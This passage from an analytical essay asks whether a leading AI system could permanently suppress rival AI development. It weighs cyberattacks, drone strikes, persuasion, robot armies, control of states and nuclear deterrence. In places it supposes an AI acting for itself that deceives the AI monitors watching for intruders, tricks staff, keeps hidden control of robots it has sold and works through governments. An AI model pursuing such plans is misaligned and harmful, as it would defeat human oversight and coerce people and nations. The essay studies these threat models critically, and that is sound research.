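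Even a small difference can decide a particular contest. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor, Astra, solved it in every completed run. But neither model faced an opponent, so we can't tell from this result whether a laboratory defended by Sol could keep Astra out. Defenders might only need to notice the attack and disconnect the system, which could be much easier than attacking.

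### If the gap were much wider

Someone who expects a very fast takeoff could reply that a sufficiently capable AI would defeat all these defences. It might break into rival laboratories' computers months before it acted, corrupt their backups, deceive the AI systems watching for intruders, and persuade or trick employees into carrying its software into isolated buildings. Even an offline copy would be at risk once the developer restored it, because the attacker might still be hidden in the equipment.

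This reply is hard to rule out. Defences that work against a slightly stronger attacker may fail against one that understands the defenders' systems far better than the defenders do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) also points out that AI models can do many tasks only when they have enough computing power to reason at length, which makes their capabilities harder to know. A test run with limited computing power could miss what a suppressor would be able to do.

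However, a wider gap in hacking ability would not remove every obstacle. A network attack cannot erase a disconnected drive locked in a safe, or what researchers remember. The attacker would have to wait for someone to use the drive, or find a person or machine to reach it. Any rival it had not discovered would keep working. A large advantage in hacking therefore seems more likely to cause long and repeated delays than to stop all rival development permanently.

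Tests with active defenders would provide better evidence. Researchers could have one AI attack a realistic copy of a laboratory while another defended it, and repeat the test with the defender's model three, six and twelve months behind the attacker's. If defenders a year behind could still detect most attacks, the attacker would need a very large lead. If defenders only three months behind could not, a suppressor might need little more than the leads developers already have. AISI plans to test a new version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This would help separate a model's ability to break in from what it can do once inside, but would not by itself measure how well it avoids a security team.

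Separate tests are needed to measure how quickly a laboratory could recover from an attack. A laboratory could assume that it had lost everything connected to a network, then time how long its staff took to resume training from offline copies on clean machines. If recovery took two weeks, the suppressing AI would have to attack successfully every two weeks to keep that laboratory stopped. The test would be more informative if some backups contained hidden damage and the staff did not know which ones.

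## Enforcing a ban in the physical world

A cyberattack cannot destroy offline copies of AI models, spare chips in a warehouse or researchers' knowledge. An AI system enforcing a ban would have to physically reach buildings, machines and people in many countries, and do so again whenever someone rebuilt.

| Capability | What the suppressor would need it for |
|---|---|
| Surveillance on the ground | Looking inside suspected sites, counting chips, watching people who could start again |
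| Transport | Reaching sites quickly and taking equipment away |
| Force | Overcoming owners, guards or police who refuse entry |
| Repair | Keeping its own machines and data centres working |
| Energy | Running them even if a government cuts off the supply |
| Replacement hardware | Making or buying new chips and machines as old ones fail |

A large state has most of these within its borders, but an AI acting for itself would have to get them from people or build them. It would also depend on data centres as vulnerable as the ones it wanted to close.

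### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Data centres like these have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these offer no protection against a drone.

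The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that more than six months after Iran's strikes, one facility in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, with no date for completing repairs. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers permanently lost data. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by hitting its cooling, transformers or generators instead of its chips. AI data centres also tend to be much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets.

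Amazon stayed in business throughout, despite the strikes. Banking apps and company services in the Gulf failed, but AP describes the overall disruption as local and limited. AWS operates in 39 regions and told its customers to move to other regions. An AI developer could do the same if it had spare capacity and copies of its files elsewhere.

Suppose a suppressor wanted to keep 500 large data centres closed, and each strike closed one for six months. It would need 1,000 successful strikes a year, or nearly three a day, for as long as the ban lasted. A state could probably supply the weapons, since Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the Emirates alone. Firing them year after year into dozens of countries, including some with nuclear weapons, would be much harder.

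Data centre owners would also adapt. Emirati officials have suggested building them underground and placing drone defences nearby, according to The Wall Street Journal. Brookings warns that such measures are expensive and may not hold off a sustained swarm of cheap drones, but an underground site would be harder to find.

### Bombing nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran

Like nuclear programmes, AI projects need large, vulnerable buildings but also rely on knowledge and materials that people can move elsewhere.

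In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the attack caused a substantial delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources and finds that the attack forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route, but also prompted a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

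If a suppressor provoked the same reaction, its rival would replace a visible laboratory with a hidden project that the suppressor would have to find. The suppressor might accept this if it needed only a few years, since the harder route did delay Iraq. But a response like Iraq's would be a serious problem for a permanent ban.

The attacks on Iran were much larger. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign, and President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reports that an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months.

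Later estimates are similar. According to Middle East Eye (2026), which cites Reuters, US intelligence agencies believed before the attack that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated about nine months to a year, which implies a delay of three to nine months. A second war began in February 2026, and after more than two months of bombing the estimate had not changed. The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* explains that this is partly because the new strikes focused on conventional military targets, although Israel did hit some significant nuclear facilities.

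The bombing destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's known enrichment plants. But CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, still could not locate in November 2026. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, the day the bombing started.

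The agency has also been unable to verify what happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* puts the stockpile before the strikes at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. The head of the IAEA said in June 2026 that most people believed it was still near Isfahan. Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites and says talks about their return cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks.

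So the attackers destroyed buildings but lost much of their ability to monitor what remained. Stored chips and copied weights would be an AI project's equivalent of the uranium, and a developer that had just been bombed would have good reason to hide them.

### Working through people and governments

An AI with no army could try to get people to enforce the ban for it. The simplest way is to pay them. An AI with money could hire investigators, drivers and guards through a company, and they might never learn who employed them. But a security contractor has no right to enter a rival's laboratory, and some people would go to the police if asked to break in.

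An alliance with a government would bring legal authority and soldiers. The AI might offer that government an economic or military advantage, and the government might have its own reasons to want foreign laboratories closed. But the government might also prefer to control the AI rather than work with it.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which remain useful when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which opponents can neutralise once they find out. Nuclear weapons are public. A drone swarm that a laboratory has built in secret is covert, because the state would confiscate it if it found out. According to the essay, usually only states can hold public capabilities. This makes a lasting ban especially hard for an AI to enforce, since it could not keep governments obedient for years by threatening them with a weapon it dared not reveal.

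The remaining option is persuasion, for which there is now good experimental evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes.

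The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

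In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7.

Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

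An AI that can do this is still far from being able to direct a state. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers for a median of 14 minutes or less, with at most £1 at stake. An official who orders the closure of a laboratory risks their career, answers to lawyers and colleagues, and hears from people who want the laboratory to stay open. The official's successors would also have to keep it closed. The AI would need to reach the right people, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect access to communication systems to become more tightly controlled as AI grows more capable.

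However, an AI might need to persuade only a few well-placed people, and it could talk to them every day. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep the persuasive effect from fading. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence by choosing which positions it argues for. If several governments relied on the same AI for advice, it would already have access to their officials.

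### Building robots instead

If the suppressor used machines to enforce the ban, it would not have to keep people loyal. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Manufacturers also built about 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten months, and 16 million drones.

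The four-legged robots already do inspection, security and surveillance work. Most humanoids can do little useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing, so Denain and Rivière regard their rapid growth as an unreliable guide to the future. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is more optimistic about what robots will soon be able to do. He notes that people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s, and concludes that the main thing missing is AI good enough to control them. Current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but searching a building while its occupants resist would be considerably harder.

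Even with an excellent AI, someone would have to make the robots. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more in Western countries, though converting a car factory can take less than a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year if all the reducers went to them.

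Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots could now do most manual work. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the factories, and leave out robots that help build more robots.

Binder examines that second possibility. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. He then replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy can itself produce. Using a method that goes back to von Neumann, he calculates the highest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested what they produced. He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction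 delays. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed Binder for its podcast, summarises the result as roughly annual doubling even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

This rate applies to an economy that is already fully automated. Starting from today's factories, Binder expects total output to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. Robot production could grow much faster because it starts so low, reaching tens of millions within a few years. His calculation also assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, which he says current systems are not close to.

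### How long a robot police force would take

The number of robots in use is less certain than the number made each year. If output quadrupled every year, as a six-month doubling time implies, and every robot still worked, there were about 20,000 humanoids at the end of 2025.

Suppose the suppressor wants to occupy 500 large data centres, which is within the range of estimates for the number of sites above 10 MW. Suppose also that each site needs 200 robots on duty at any time. Allowing for charging and repairs doubles that to 400, and another 400 are needed to transport equipment, search other buildings and respond to resistance. That makes 800 robots per site and 400,000 in total. These inputs are guesses, but halving or doubling any one of them would at most halve or double the total.

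If the stock doubles every d years, the time needed to grow from S₀ robots to S is

t = d × log₂(S / S₀)

Going from 20,000 to 400,000 takes about 4.3 doublings. Going from 20,000 to the 8 million shown in the table, a force large enough for 10,000 sites, takes about 8.6.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Years to 400,000 | Years to 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Recent growth in humanoid production | 2.2 | 4.3 |
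| 9 months | Slower growth expected by the end of 2027 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 12 months | A fully automated economy | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 24 months | A pessimistic case with long construction delays | 8.6 | 17.3 |

A force of 400,000 robots is small by industrial standards. At $30,000 per robot, it would cost $12 billion, less than a quarter of the cost of one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, which The Wall Street Journal puts at $50 billion or more. At the factory density Denain and Rivière use, one plant somewhat smaller than Tesla's in Texas could make them all in a year. Governments would notice such a plant but might not find it suspicious, since the same robots could work in warehouses.

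Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. Even the fastest case takes more than three times as long as the seven-month gap between American and Chinese AI models. A leader whose research had sped up tenfold could design better robots, but it would still have to wait for factories to be built and gears to be made. Rivals could build robots too. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rivals' production. By the same arithmetic, a seven-month head start gives it only about 1.5 times.

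The table also assumes that the suppressor controls every humanoid in the world. If it controlled one in twenty, it would need 8.6 doublings to reach 400,000. It might do better by secretly keeping control of robots it had sold, which would already be spread across many countries. But their owners could switch them off, and would have a reason to after the first misuse.

### Inheriting the police and the army

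Much of this difficulty disappears if the suppressor already governs through existing states. It would then have inspectors, courts, customs officers, soldiers and power stations, and could close a laboratory by order instead of bombing it. Police could search the premises for offline drives, courts could forbid researchers to continue, and customs officers could stop chip shipments. If the suppressor governed through the United States, it would have authority over the companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

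The suppressor could also publicize its capabilities. The threat of force would then often be enough to deter rivals, and enforcement would be mostly routine inspections.

This is a good answer for sites inside the states that the suppressor governs. Elsewhere, the suppressor would have the same difficulty as the United States and Israel, which were far stronger than Iran and could destroy its buildings but could not get inspectors back in. Nuclear-armed states would be even harder to coerce. The argument also leaves open how the suppressor came to govern. A government that used an AI for advice would still give the orders itself, and its officials could ignore advice to close laboratories that their country depended on.

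A suppressor with one powerful state behind it could combine the two approaches, using human police and soldiers at first and replacing them with robots as factories produced more. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need supports political accountability. Full automation would remove that need, along with the chance that soldiers might refuse an order. At the growth rates above, however, the suppressor would depend on human forces for at least two years, and probably much longer, and they could refuse to enforce the ban during that time.

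## Cheaper, copied and distributed AI development

A ban enforced by robots or soldiers would take years to organise, and AI would become easier to build in the meantime. Models and research methods spread, each level of capability takes less compute to reach over time, and developers are learning to train across many small sites. Wu argues that because researchers share so much knowledge, rivals could soon match a leader's breakthrough. They would also need only enough technology to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to develop than the means to dominate everyone.

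In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom explained that sharing algorithms narrows a lead. Developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier. He thought a single company was more likely to make a critical discovery in secret than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. He concluded that openness makes a singleton less likely.

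### Models that anyone can copy

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people can copy the files, pass them on, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines that nobody monitors. A suppressor could force a website to delete its copy but would have no list of everyone who had already downloaded it.

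How much this matters depends partly on how good the published models are. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for January to May 2026 uses a lenient test that counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which supports the stricter figure.

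In July 2026, AISI reported a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

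Later measurements vary more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capability for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture-assembly photographs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has restricted chip rentals and American developers are making it harder to copy their models' abilities.

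All these figures could be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the real gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. It adds that tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

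### Having a model and building a better one

A six-month-old model can still do a great deal. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Hardware may not be an obstacle for long either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

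But a downloaded model does not improve by itself. To stay six months behind the frontier, its owner must keep training new models or keep receiving them from someone else. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could do this. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could take them past the frontier, but the leaders have more chips for experiments and probably the best researchers.

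Developers can copy a new method quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with far less computing power. But even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

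Training on another model's outputs, often called distillation, helps more. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones. R1 answered 71.5 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After this training, a model with nearly as many active parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with about 25 times fewer scored 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation could make a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller, but not remove it.

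A suppressor could cut off this source by keeping its best model to itself. The lags reported in 2026 were measured while leading companies sold access to their models, researchers changed jobs freely and rivals published much of their work. If those conditions ended, followers would probably fall further behind. But any project that started after the ban, even ten years later, could still begin with the best weights published before the ban.

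### Stolen weights and leaked methods

Weights can also be leaked without their developer's consent. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. The French developer Mistral had given a company early access to one of its models, and in January 2024 an employee of that company leaked a version of it. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's network, because the people involved already had access.

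Developers can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data leaves their network. Sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. A limit would not stop an employee from copying the model to a portable drive, and a developer that serves millions of customers has to let some data out.

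Methods are easier to steal because a useful one may fit on a few pages or in someone's memory. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Researchers also take knowledge with them legally when they change employers. Epoch AI notes that they move in both directions, so the leaders gain knowledge this way too.

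Stealing the leader's weights could help a rival more than an open-weight release would, because the rival could get the leader's current model instead of one several months old. The rival would match the leader at first but fall behind again if it had fewer chips. If the stolen model could do AI research by itself, it would also speed up the rival's progress, though by less than the leader's, because the rival could run fewer copies. A suppressor that gained its lead from automated research would therefore have to protect those weights better than anything else it owned.

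### The falling cost of a given capability

Suppose a model with some dangerous capability takes C₀ operations to train today. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, the compute needed after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

and the time until it has fallen by a factor F is

t = ln F / ln g

The table starts with a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train, or about 290 days on 100,000 H100s. It shows how long it would be before a smaller site could train an equally capable model in the same time.

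| H100s needed | Fall in required compute | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 times | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 100 times | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 times | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

At the slowest of these rates, a project that now needs one of the world's largest data centres would fit into a shipping container in just over six years. Sites with fewer than 10,000 H100s are already hard to recognise in satellite searches. Koopmanschap and Barten add that secret chip factories would eventually become feasible as the chips needed became simpler.

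The rate of three is close to an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to values of g from about 1.8 to 5.3. Work that Epoch AI's researchers published in 2025 supports a rate of about six. Late in 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI argued that the rate might be as high as 60 for capabilities that some model has already reached, but he described his analysis as quick and said it might contain major mistakes.

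Epoch AI's data on individual models help to explain why the estimates differ so much. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 7 points higher than the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute. They were released 21 months apart, which implies a g of at least 2.8. But the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released only three months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 4,000-fold in a year. The difference between R1 and Claude more likely reflects how the two companies work and what the follower could learn from others. Estimates based on how little compute followers need to catch up therefore measure copying as well as better algorithms.

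### Whether costs would keep falling under a ban

These rates come from a period when companies ran ever larger experiments and researchers published many of their results. Epoch AI reports that leading developers spend most of their computing power on experiments, partly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy from the leaders. If a suppressor stopped large experiments, hidden projects would have fewer ways to learn which ideas work.

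Some discoveries also help large projects more than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose efficiency advantage grows with training compute. A hidden project limited to small training runs might gain less than the historical average.

But costs would not stop falling at once. Researchers have published many methods that nobody has yet combined, and former employees of leading companies know others that remain secret. Open-weight models could help hidden projects write code and analyse results. If g fell from 3 to 1.5, a hundredfold reduction in cost would take 11 years instead of 4. At 1.2, it would take 25. A ban that slowed progress that much could gain decades, but nobody has tried to stop AI research worldwide, so there is no good evidence for any particular rate.

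### Training across many sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. A model with 72 billion parameters produces about 144 gigabytes of updates, at two bytes per parameter. Sending these over a one-gigabit connection takes 19 minutes. If a training step took ten seconds, chips exchanging updates over this connection after every step would be idle about 99 per cent of the time.

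Developers can avoid most of this waiting by exchanging updates less often. Google DeepMind researchers described one method, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site receives a copy of the model and trains it on its own data for several hundred steps. It then sends out only the total change in its copy's weights. A coordinator averages the changes from all the sites, applies the result to the shared model and sends the new version back. In its simplest form, the update is

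θ_new = θ_old + (1/K) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)

where θ stands for the model's weights, K is the number of sites and Δ is the change each site sends. In a test with eight groups of chips, the researchers matched the results of ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the example above, 500 steps take 83 minutes, so 19 minutes of sending is tolerable, and compressing the updates reduces it further.

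Public projects have used related methods to train fairly large models over the internet. In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (fragments of text). In May 2025 it followed with INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. The company started from an existing open-weight model that time, and so avoided most of the cost. In Covenant-72B, one of the largest public runs of 2026, volunteers around the world trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

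Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI's speculative estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025, are about 140 and 1,000 times higher. A single hidden site with 100 H100s could have completed the Covenant run in four and a half months. A small secret data centre could therefore have produced anything that distributed training over the internet has produced so far.

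A wealthy government could go much further. With 16 H100s at each of 1,000 sites, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 days at the usual efficiency, or in 36 days if distributing the work halved the chips' output. The chips would cost $500 million at the 2025 price of $500,000 per group of 16. No site would exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Baker and colleagues therefore say inspectors must rule out large, decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

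But reaching 10^27 FLOP would take such a network five to ten years. Each site must also hold a full copy of the model and its training records, which take up about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 72 billion parameters would nearly fill the memory of 16 H100s. One with a trillion parameters would need about 200 H100s per site, unless the developer split the model between sites, which requires more frequent communication.

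Distribution also makes secrecy harder in some ways, because the training traffic has to travel over outside networks and more sites mean more people who could reveal the project. If each of 1,000 sites had a 1 per cent chance of discovery in a year, ten would be found on average, and investigators might trace their connections to the rest. But the run could continue after losing some of its sites, so a raid that would end a centralised project might only slow a distributed one.

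### Rivals too weak to matter

Cheaper, copied and distributed development makes total prevention harder every year. A suppressor that only wanted to stay ahead could let weak projects continue, because what counts as a threat depends on its own strength. Suppose its progress multiplies the compute that a threatening rival would need by h each year, before better algorithms reduce it. The requirement after t years is then

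C_threat(t) = C₀ × (h / g)^t

The suppressor's task gets easier over time only if its lead grows faster than the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls. If h is 10 and g is 3, a rival would need 37 times as much compute after three years as it needs now. If h is 2 and g is still 3, it would need about 70 per cent less than it needs now.

According to Epoch AI, the gap in capability between developers could widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same, because developers with more chips can run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up their own research. This effect is small so far, but Epoch AI expects it to become more important within a few years.

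But some dangers do not depend on the size of the lead. Bostrom describes a future in which a destructive microorganism is cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against. A model that could design one would be dangerous however far ahead the suppressor was, and under the first formula, the compute needed to train it would keep falling. Computer security already offers a milder example. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

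A state trying to suppress rival AI development would have to protect its population from such attacks. An AI acting for itself might care less about a pathogen, unless it still needed people to maintain its hardware, but it would have good reason to fear attacks on its computers. Either could tolerate weak rivals only if its defences improved quickly enough.

Weak rivals might also make an unexpected discovery. Bostrom points out that if suitable hardware is plentiful and only one final idea is missing, shared knowledge makes a small group more likely to find that idea first. Each group's chance would then be roughly proportional to its size, so a thousand small teams could together have as good a chance as one large laboratory. A suppressor that let them keep working would have to watch all of them to catch the one that succeeded.

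### Banning the research itself

Researchers at MIRI conclude that controlling chips is not enough and that a lasting ban must also cover research. *Why a research ban?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, supports this by noting that a single 2017 paper introduced the algorithm that made today's language models practical. Nobody knows whether AI that can build smarter AI is one such breakthrough away or five. If powerful AI could ever be trained on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become far more oppressive and would fail sooner.

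*Why a research ban?* argues that a ban could slow research a great deal without being perfect. It concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form underground networks. But it guesses that making publication illegal would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies. If 100,000 people were able to do this work, for example, 100 would remain. Police and intelligence agencies would be left to deal with the remaining researchers, who would also lose most of their funding.

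The website compares these researchers to people who enrich uranium in a garage, but enrichment needs rare material and special equipment, while early work on an algorithm may need very little. The largest model in the 2017 paper trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, and a single H100 could now do the same work in less than a day. Inspectors who searched only for large groups of chips would miss a similar experiment.

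Still, the 2017 experiment did not show how important the transformer would become. Researchers learned this over several years by publishing their results, building on one another's work and training models thousands of times larger. A ban on publication and large experiments would obstruct this work, even if it could not prevent the original idea. Controls on chips and research therefore support each other, since people who have ideas but no chips cannot easily test whether those ideas work at scale. Koopmanschap and Barten leave for future work how much a research ban would slow the fall in required compute.

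MIRI's proposal also assumes that governments agree on the danger and that the public largely accepts the law, so colleagues and neighbours might report illegal research. An AI that imposed a ban against people's wishes could read far more messages than any police force, but it would have fewer willing informants and might provoke researchers to resist. It would probably continue its own AI research to stay ahead, and any discovery that leaked would help the people it was trying to stop.

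Someone who has already decided to break the law could use many copies of an open-weight model on an isolated computer. The threat of prison may deter a human scientist from helping, but it has no effect on the copies. The person would have no colleagues who could inform on them and no messages that could be intercepted. The main limit would be the number of chips available to run the copies and test their ideas.

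## Nuclear retaliation

A suppressor that had found a rival project and could destroy it might still have to leave it alone if the project was in a country with nuclear weapons. A government that saw an enemy destroying its AI industry might respond with a nuclear strike. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

The suppressor could try to destroy the country's nuclear weapons before the country could use them, which strategists call a counterforce strike. Nuclear states guard against this by spreading out their weapons and hiding some of them. This gives them a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack on their forces. Britain relies on submarines alone. The United States also has bombers and missiles in hardened underground silos. Russia and China have all of these, as well as missiles on trucks that can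 leave their bases and hide.

A small nuclear force that can survive an attack protects a weak state against a much stronger one. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, war between major powers was like a wrestling match that depended on size, strength and skill. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed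 rival.

An AI system that wanted to stop AI projects in a nuclear-armed country could deter the country from retaliating, make retaliation impossible, or keep its attacks too limited to provoke a nuclear response.

### Attacks too small to provoke a nuclear response

Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. By the same reasoning, few governments would start a nuclear war over a cyberattack that set one laboratory back three months, especially if they were unsure who was responsible.

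But a suppressor has to stop every project and keep it stopped, and at some point a government might conclude that it was about to lose the ability to defend itself. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay about states that use AI, describes how a leading state might weaken a rival through many small steps, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. It warns that nobody can predict which step will be too much, because a leader may tolerate a great deal and then overreact to something minor. If a suppressor needed 100 such steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear response, the chance of provoking at least one would be about 63 per cent.

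*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Either country would therefore start a nuclear war if it tried to destroy the other's AI industry all at once.

A state with its own nuclear weapons could threaten a further strike if the victim retaliated. This threat is weak as long as both sides can destroy each other. If the victim knew its retaliation would fail, the threat would be much stronger, and the victim might give in without a fight.

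### The case for an affordable disarming strike

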